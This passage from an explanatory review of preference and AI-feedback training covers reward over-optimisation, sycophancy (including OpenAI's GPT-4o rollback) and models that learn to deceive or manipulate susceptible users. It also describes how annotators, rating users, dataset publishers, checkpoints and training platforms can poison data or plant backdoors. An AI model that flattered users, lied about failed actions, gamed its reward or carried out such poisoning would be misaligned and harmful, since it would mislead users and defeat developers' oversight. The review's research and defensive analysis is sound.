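According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers and can also help where such answers exist, for instance by penalising faulty reasoning that reaches the correct result. *Autorubric* (2026) provides modest evidence from a small experiment, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and answers became a third shorter. However,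 the researchers used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which tends to inflate the result. The training score began to decline after the third pass through the data.

### How AI feedback compares with human feedback

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels under equal conditions, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The large version of Google's PaLM 2 model acted as judge, and the smallest version was the policy. People evaluated the results.

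| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 71% | 73% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 63% | 64% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (fine-tuned model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

Evaluators who compared summaries and helpful answers side by side showed no significant preference between those from models trained on human feedback and those from models trained on AI feedback. In a test on summaries, training on both kinds of feedback together did no better than training on human feedback alone.

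The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On summaries, they were correct 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The resulting policies still performed about equally well, so a reward model's accuracy on stored pairs is an imperfect guide to the policy it will produce.

The judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while human annotators agree with each other on roughly 73% to 77%. This comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because the researchers kept only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. The comparison is also three years old and covers short texts that people can evaluate without special knowledge. It is weak evidence of how well a judge evaluates long programs or research reports, where the judge and the human evaluator could both miss the same error.

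### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published the most about its current practice. In January 2026, *Claude's new constitution* announced a replacement for the company's old list of principles. The new document explains why Anthropic wants its models to have certain values and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. Claude models use it to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings are AI feedback, although the announcement does not explain how Anthropic uses them in training.

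People still give feedback alongside AI models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's training and testing, names both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and mentions crowdworkers who select preferred answers. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the account of training again mentions crowdworkers but no longer names either method, and it gives the constitution's values as the aim. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and preference data for reinforcement learning. An outsider can conclude that the company combines human and AI judgements, but not in what proportions.

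Kenton and colleagues write that AI feedback could become a dominant method for tasks without known answers. They also think developers might naturally use one generation of models to judge the next. Their study is a research experiment with Gemini models, so it is not evidence of how Google trains its products.

### Cheaper labels and repeated errors

AI feedback was already much cheaper than human feedback in 2023. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices, with each pair judged twice, while a human comparison cost $0.67. At those rates, the AI comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $11,000, and the same number of human comparisons about $122,000. The estimate leaves out the work of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

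An AI judge also makes it faster to change what counts as a good answer, because a developer can edit the principles and have the judge label everything again without recruiting and instructing new annotators. A written list of principles is easier to examine than tens of thousands of private labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. AI feedback also means fewer people have to spend their working day reading abusive text.

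A single AI judge is more consistent than a group of annotators, but it also repeats its mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the judge prefers an answer and the probability that people do. Suppose 45% of people would prefer the longer of two answers, while the judge prefers it with probability 60%. Collecting more AI labels makes the estimate of 60% more precise but doesn't move it closer to 45%. Human annotators can also share a bias, as they might with the confident election answer, but their individual quirks partly cancel out, while a single judge's quirks affect the whole dataset.

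Position is the easiest of these biases to measure. Lee and colleagues showed judges each pair of summaries twice, in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first, and the smallest did so in 56%, almost always the second. Averaging the two results corrects for this but requires running the judge twice. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first and 0.1 to the other, each answer averages 0.5, so the pair no longer biases the reward model but also provides no information about which answer is better.

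Length is harder to deal with. Summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback averaged 164 characters, against 132 for the fine-tuned model, and adjusting for length removed more than half of the margin by which their win rate exceeded 50%. The policy trained on human feedback wrote summaries averaging 161 characters, so the bias is not specific to AI feedback.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In one helpful-dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and human evaluators still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. The experiment did not measure whether the judge had this bias, but if it did, the bias did not cancel the benefit of training.

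### Fewer things to trust

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge as a function, $R=P_\theta(X,C)$. The verdict $R$ depends on the model's weights $\theta$, the answers $X$ and the context $C$, which includes the instructions, criteria and examples. With human feedback, a developer has to trust many annotators, each responsible for a small part of the labels. With AI feedback, the developer mostly has to trust the judge's weights, prompt and principles instead.

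In *Constitutional AI*, one judge model produced all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which made up 57% of the combined preference data. Each of the 16 principles governed about 11,400 comparisons on average, or 3.6% of the combined data. Someone who secretly rewrote one principle could therefore influence thousands of labels at once, while an annotator would have to mislabel those pairs one at a time.

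The prompt affects the feedback even when nobody tampers with it. Lee and colleagues gave the same large judge different prompts for judging summaries. Its agreement with human labels was highest, at 78.0%, with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, and lowest, at 69.8%, when eight solved examples replaced the reasoning. In a separate test of two prompts, evaluators preferred the policy trained on labels from the more detailed prompt in 59% of direct comparisons.

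The judge's weights are the hardest part to inspect, because reading its instructions and a sample of its verdicts may not reveal everything it passes on. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge could transmit a behavioural trait to a neutral model through its choices alone, at one bit per comparison. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended this to GRPO, where the policy was trained only on its own answers and the judge's scores. The researchers detected no transfer when they gave the same preference to judges built from other data or on another model, so the effect seems to depend on the judge's particular weights and not only on its preference. Both findings are recent, and neither shows how strong the effect would be when training a commercial model.

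AI feedback can also depend indirectly on human labels. In the version of *Constitutional AI* with step-by-step reasoning, the judge had been trained with RLHF, so errors or tampering in its preference data could have affected the labels it gave. Using each generation of models to judge the next would lengthen this chain of dependence. Developers also use models to check the training itself. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used tools based on an earlier Claude model to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims.

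AI feedback leaves fewer things to trust, which makes some checks easier. A developer can keep a fixed copy of the AI judge and rerun it on the same pairs after every change to its prompt to see which verdicts change. Developers can also test human annotators on pairs with known answers and record changes to their instructions, but they can't keep a fixed copy of the annotators. Outsiders can check less. They can examine the stated aims in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which anyone is free to read and reuse, but they would also need the judge, its prompts and the rankings to find out whether the rankings followed those aims.

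## How feedback training distorts behaviour without an attacker

Feedback contains errors even when nobody has tampered with it, and training reinforces any behaviour that scores highly because of those errors. The resulting behaviour can be strange enough to look like the work of an attacker, so a developer who suspects tampering needs to know how badly a model can behave without it.

### When the score rises and quality falls

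In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model answers a prompt with A 49% of the time, B 49% of the time and C 2% of the time. The true quality of the answers is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 for a superficial feature that only C has. A therefore gets a reward of 0.54, B gets 0.36 and C gets 0.64.

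The exact solution given earlier, which multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then gives these results:

| KL penalty | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta=0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Training with the stronger penalty improves the model, because the reward correctly ranks A above B. Under the weaker penalty, the model nearly always gives C, the worst of the three answers, even though its average reward is at its highest. A developer who checked the reward on the starting model's answers would probably have thought it was sound, because only one in fifty of those answers was C.

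Researchers often link this effect, called reward over-optimisation, to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, the proxies. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

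They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

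The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ reflects how much real quality the optimisation gains, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1, at $d=2$, which means choosing from about 148 answers. The score falls to 0.75 at $d=3$ and to zero at $d=4$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$.

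Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

The KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but did not steer it away from the proxy's errors. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at any given distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

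Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the curve. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point above average in quality, on average. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. The researchers mainly attribute the fall in quality to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data. The researchers had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments.

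### The same curve with other methods

DPO still over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate against human-written summaries rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. The win rates were based on GPT-4's judgements, which are also an imperfect measure of quality.

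The paper also found that, with DPO, the share of preference pairs that the implicit rewards ranked correctly had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries. A developer monitoring the run could therefore see good training statistics while the model got worse.

Rubrics have the same weakness. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score that training was optimising kept rising, to 72%, but the score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600.

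The hump is common, but an imperfect reward doesn't always produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, since only the differences between rewards matter. An error matters when it favours some answers over others, because a policy can exploit it. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

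More honest data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the stand-in experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the data grows. The researchers chose among or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels, so the exact rate may differ in practice.

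Another remedy is to collect new feedback on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should raise the peak if each round behaves like the first. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later evidence that retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

All these experiments treat some judge's verdict as the truth. They leave out the cases in which people themselves prefer the worse answer.

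### Why agreeable answers win

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, they told the assistant they didn't think its answer was right and asked if it was sure. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when challenged it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it also examined the feedback behind such behaviour.

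The researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues collected. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, so the labellers were not rewarding agreement alone.

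No single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can turn a small preference into a strong habit. Suppose people choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24. A policy that starts out agreeing half the time would agree 62% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.5, and 99% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.05. (A real policy faces many competing features at once, so this is the effect of one feature in isolation.)

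Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions, comparing a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a truthful one that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher 95% of the time, but that figure overstates the problem because the correction gave no explanation and the agreeable answer was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually won, though the agreeable answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more labels from people who can't check the facts would not solve the problem.

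It is less clear how much sycophancy comes from preference training itself. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 versions of open models from five families would drop a stated answer when the user objected. This behaviour was largely absent from the purely pretrained models and present in every version with later training. That later training includes supervised fine-tuning, so the result does not show that preference training alone is responsible. Preference data that mildly favour agreement probably add to sycophancy and fail to remove what is already there.

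### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025, but later withdrew it because of sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes rate agreeable answers higher, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had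 focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the update.

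The A/B test could hardly have shown whether the new reward encouraged flattery, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the reward used. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will flatter more and also do well in a test based on them.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release, even when the A/B results look good.

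This is the clearest public case of ordinary feedback distorting a widely used model, but the explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

### Learning which users to mislead

Training on ratings can also produce harmful behaviour that most users never see, unlike the sycophancy of the updated GPT-4o, which any user could notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, on conversations that simulated users, played by another language model, had rated good or bad.

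In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users talked about a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, as they might with a therapist. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it.

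Most real people would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Background notes in the conversation suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to the rest. Treating the groups differently earned more reward than treating everyone well or everyone badly. Other differences between the users' backgrounds also produced the effect, so it did not depend on the notes calling anyone gullible.

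Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to show the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. The benchmarks didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour, which would explain the scores. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor that training produces without an attacker.

The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

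The experiment used no real users, and some of its scenarios are artificial. It shows that the training method can produce targeted manipulation if a small group rewards it, but it does not show that any commercial chatbot behaves this way. Paid annotators are a safer source of feedback in one respect, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. When users rate answers, the policy has information about them from the conversation, and often from a stored memory.

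### Telling an accident from an attack

A flipped label looks like an honest mistake, so a single record is not enough to establish anyone's intent. Williams and colleagues' list of ordinary reasons for imperfect feedback even includes users who rate strategically to encourage harmful behaviour.

Whether bad feedback is deliberate matters more once the developer tries to correct it. Honest annotators will generally follow clearer instructions, but an attacker can read them and adapt. A flaw can also change form after a fix without an attacker. The booking chatbot replaced lies with discouragement because the filter didn't block discouragement.

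The specificity of a behaviour is better evidence of whether someone planted it. Accidental flaws tend to follow features that are common in the data and plausibly connected with approval, such as length, agreement or apologies. The targeting of susceptible users was much narrower, but it was still connected with approval, because those users gave higher ratings for harmful encouragement. A planted trigger needs no such connection, so honest feedback is a less likely explanation if a model stops refusing dangerous requests whenever an odd phrase appears. However, a reward model can also pick up a meaningless pattern by chance.

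The visibility of a problem is a weak guide to whether someone caused it deliberately. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within days of release because the behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations. But the model trained with 2% susceptible users behaved normally in most conversations, as a backdoored model would, even though nobody had planned it. Good benchmark results therefore can't rule out either a backdoor or an accidental problem that affects only a small share of conversations.

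A developer cannot find tampering just by counting wrong labels. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues added random Bradley-Terry disagreement, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, or about 101,000. If an attacker flipped 3,000 of the pairs, a poison rate of 1%, the tampering would be easy to miss among so many wrong labels. The distribution of wrong labels is more informative than their number. Bradley-Terry disagreement is most frequent when two answers are nearly equal in quality, so a cluster of wrong labels on pairs with an obvious winner, or on a single subject, would need another explanation. That explanation could still be innocent, such as a badly worded instruction or a misconception that many annotators share.

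The most direct test is to train a second model in the same way but without the suspect data. If both models flatter users, the suspect data are not needed to explain the flattery. If only the first model does, and the difference persists when the developer repeats the training, the suspect data are probably the cause. The developer would still have to find out whether the people who supplied the data meant to cause the flattery.

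## Who can reach the feedback: annotators, vendors, users, platforms and insiders

A developer who suspects that someone planted a behaviour in a model needs to know who could have done it. Several people and organisations handle a preference pair before it is used in training. A customer or a paid annotator writes the prompt. An annotator, often working through a labelling company, compares the model's answers, and the company sends the record to the developer. The developer may then mix it with a public dataset and load everything into training software.

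Someone could interfere at any of these points, but most of the people involved control only part of the process.

| Who has access | What they can change | What they can see | What normally checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels, sometimes prompts | The instructions and their own pairs | Screening, test questions, second opinions |
| Labelling company | Labels and the choice of annotators, sometimes prompts and answers | The instructions and every pair in the project | Samples that the developer labels again |
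| User of the product | Prompts and ratings | The answers to their own prompts | Filters on the ratings, tests before release |
| Dataset publisher | Prompts, answers and labels | Their own data, but not what the developer adds | Inspection by other users of the data |
| Publisher of a starting model | The weights that training starts from | Their own training, but not the developer's | File scans and tests of the model's behaviour |
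| Training platform | Labels, scores and weights | Everything in the training job | Inspection of the code, if it is open |
| Employee | Whatever their permissions cover | Often the data, the tests and the schedule | Code review, limited permissions, access logs |

Developers publish little about these checks, so the last column gives common practice, and a particular company may do more or less.

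### Annotators and labelling companies

Ouyang and colleagues hired their 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a labelling company. If the contractors had split the 33,000 reward-model prompts equally, each would have handled about 825, or 2.5%. They ranked a model's answers, so a dishonest contractor could have changed the rankings but not the answers. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had more control because they also wrote the user's side of each conversation. An annotator who writes the prompt and picks the better answer controls both the trigger and the label, and researchers have planted backdoors this way.

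Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Bai and colleagues mostly read samples of their workers' writing and did not filter workers by agreement. Such checks can remove careless or unqualified people but are less useful against someone who works honestly on almost everything and mislabels a single subject. Suppose that subject accounts for 16 of an annotator's 825 prompts, and the developer relabels 50 of the 825 at random. The sample has a 36% chance of containing none of the 16, and if it contains only one, the disagreement looks like an ordinary mistake.

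Asking several annotators about each pair helps, but it helps less when honest annotators often disagree. Suppose each honest annotator independently picks the better answer 80% of the time and the majority of three decides. Three honest annotators will then choose the worse answer for about 10% of pairs. If one of the three is an attacker who always votes for the worse answer, that rises to 36%, because only one of the two honest annotators has to make a mistake, and with two attackers it rises to 100%.

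A labelling company decides which annotators see which pair of responses. The company, one of its employees or an intruder in its systems could send a pair to three people who will all vote the same way, or change the records before delivery. The developer would receive three matching labels, which normally indicate careful work. The developer would need labels for the same pairs from someone outside the company to notice the problem.

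Someone who poisons the data chooses labels for their effect on the model. Other failures at a labelling company lack that aim. A careless annotator clicks without reading, while a fraudulent one may lie about their qualifications or have a chatbot do the work to get paid. In a leak, outsiders obtain instructions, answers or personal data, but the labels stay the same, though the leaked instructions could help an attacker imitate honest work.

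Careless and hostile labels also have different effects. The earlier two-answer model refuses with probability 0.6 before training, and $\beta$ is still 0.5. Suppose 100 annotators compare the refusal with the compliant answer and 80 prefer the refusal.

| Labels | Share favouring refusal | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 honest | 80% | 96% |
| 100 honest, 25 random | 74% | 92% |
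| 100 honest, 25 hostile | 64% | 83% |
| 100 honest, 100 hostile | 40% | 40% |

Random labels weaken the preference for refusing but can't reverse it, so the refusal rate stays above the original 60% however many there are. Hostile labels can push it below 60%. Labels from an annotator who secretly uses a chatbot may have an effect somewhere in between, because the chatbot's biases can all point in the same direction even though nobody chose them.

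### Users who rate answers

Many chatbots let anyone with an account rate an answer, and OpenAI used such ratings to train the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a widely used model. When OpenAI described the update, it did not explain how it filtered the ratings or limited the influence of a single account. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) cites 2024 help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that companies collect data from users for feedback training.

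*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a hostile user could do with this access. The attacker chooses the prompts and rates the answers, but a rating can only reinforce something the model has produced, so the attacker first has to get the model to state a falsehood. In the study, the attacker's prompts made the model choose at random between an ordinary answer and a false or harmful one. The attacker then rated the bad answer up and the ordinary one down. In a separate check, GPT-5 produced the attacker's content in 43% of 150 attempts, so the prompting step also works on a much stronger model.

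To test whether the ratings had a lasting effect, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The standard experiment used 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker. They used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then asked the trained model about the same subjects without the attacker's special requests.

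In one experiment, the attacker tried to train the model to treat an invented animal, the "wag", as real. Given a true and a false statement about wags, the original model picked the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker worded the requests. For false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

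In another experiment, the attacker rewarded code that doesn't check a website's security certificate, which can let an eavesdropper read or alter the traffic. The trained model chose the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks. In all these experiments, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

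Some of these effects required surprisingly few ratings. With false financial news, 100 hostile ratings produced a statistically significant change. One person could submit that many in under two hours at one rating a minute. When the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary ratings, reducing the attacker's share of the data to about 1%, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings on other subjects do little to push it back. If so, having many honest users offers less protection than one might expect.

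However, the results for false claims come from multiple-choice tests, and people rarely question chatbots that way. With open-ended questions, the attack failed to plant claims about wags or financial news in the model using datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of the ratings were hostile. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write it and the attack only had to make it do so more often.

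The researchers also tested an attacker who could put false answers straight into the training data. With the same 200 hostile examples, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. Limiting the attacker to prompts and ratings therefore removed most of the effect on these questions.

The results with DPO were also weaker. The paper describes them as comparable to those with KTO, but it reports a rate for the false statement of only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers, well below the 51% or 65% with KTO.

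The experiment also differs from a real product. The researchers simulated the attacker's logs and took the ordinary ratings from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4 rather than by users. They trained small models directly on the ratings, whereas OpenAI combined the ratings for GPT-4o with other rewards. A company might also discard ratings that follow strange requests, or notice an account that returns to the same subject a hundred times. Hillel and colleagues say they could not evaluate such safeguards, and they contacted major providers about the attack. One person would probably find ChatGPT much harder to change than Zephyr, although an attacker with many accounts could avoid some of the simpler limits.

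### Public datasets and starting models

The publisher of a preference dataset has the kind of access that let Hillel and colleagues raise the success rate to 93%. Publishers usually don't know who will use the data or what else those users will train on, but one dataset can reach many developers. For example, researchers still train on the preference data that Bai and colleagues released in 2022. Anyone can inspect public data, but a few hundred altered pairs among tens of thousands are hard to find without knowing which subject to check.

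Developers also download checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, and can use them as the starting point for the policy, the reward model or the AI judge. A hidden behaviour, or backdoor, in the policy's checkpoint may pass directly to the finished model, while one in the judge's checkpoint could distort its verdicts on genuine answers.

In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft discuss the security of coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. They warn that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on someone else's computer. Poisoning is more dangerous here than in an ordinary chatbot, which can mislead its user with a planted falsehood, because an agent with access to files and a terminal can act before the user has read anything.

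Training on clean data may not remove a backdoor already in the starting model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that work through typed commands. The largest model ran the attacker's command in about 92% of tests with the trigger and behaved normally without it. Larger models were more vulnerable, and the attack still had some success when only 0.0005% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

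Later feedback training could easily fail to remove such a backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the preference data, no pair penalises the hidden behaviour. The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the starting model, which contains the backdoor. A developer could therefore check every preference pair and still release a model with a backdoor.

An attacker can alter a checkpoint without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents an attack that edits fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the attack is called Lazarus and uses rarely active neurons, so the agent behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights, which could come from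 a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company that trains its own models is also exposed. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

A malware scan can miss a backdoor in a downloaded model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from malicious code in a model's files, which malware scanners look for. A backdoored model's files may contain no malicious code, because the harmful behaviour is part of what the model has learned.

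### Training platforms

The data and starting model can both be clean when they reach a training platform, the software or online service that runs the training. Many developers use such platforms to avoid writing the algorithms themselves. TRL, an open-source package for feedback training, had more than 8 million downloads when Entezami and Naseh wrote their paper.

In one attack researchers have studied, the platform secretly works against its customer. When a customer's preference data include the attacker's chosen subject, the platform flips some or all of the labels on that subject before training the reward model. It runs other jobs normally, so most customers would see nothing wrong. The affected customer's own copy of the data stays correct, so checking it would not reveal the attack either.

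In the experiment, the customer wanted to reduce hate speech. The preference data were 6,192 pairs from the dataset of Bai and colleagues, about a quarter of which contained hate speech. Entezami and Naseh flipped different shares of the hate-speech pairs and trained two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, as reward models. They measured accuracy on a separate, unaltered test set.

| Hate speech pairs flipped | Poison rate in all preference data | DistilBERT's accuracy | GPT-2's accuracy |
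|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | About 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | About 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | About 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | About 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Flipping every targeted pair reduced GPT-2's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. A customer would probably not recognise this drop as tampering, especially without a clean run for comparison. Overall accuracy is a poor test for an attack on one subject, because correct rankings on other subjects keep it high.

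The researchers then used PPO to train three GPT-2 policies, with 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored their answers with the clean reward model. Tampering changed the distribution of scores even when the platform had flipped only a quarter of the targeted pairs. Scores tended to fall, most clearly when the platform had flipped all of them, but the pattern differed between models.

This is limited evidence of how harmful the policies became, because the clean reward model ranked only about two pairs in three correctly. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that a large human evaluation would be more reliable. They also note that the result depends heavily on the data. An attacker would have fewer labels to flip if the chosen subject made up 1% of the pairs instead of a quarter.

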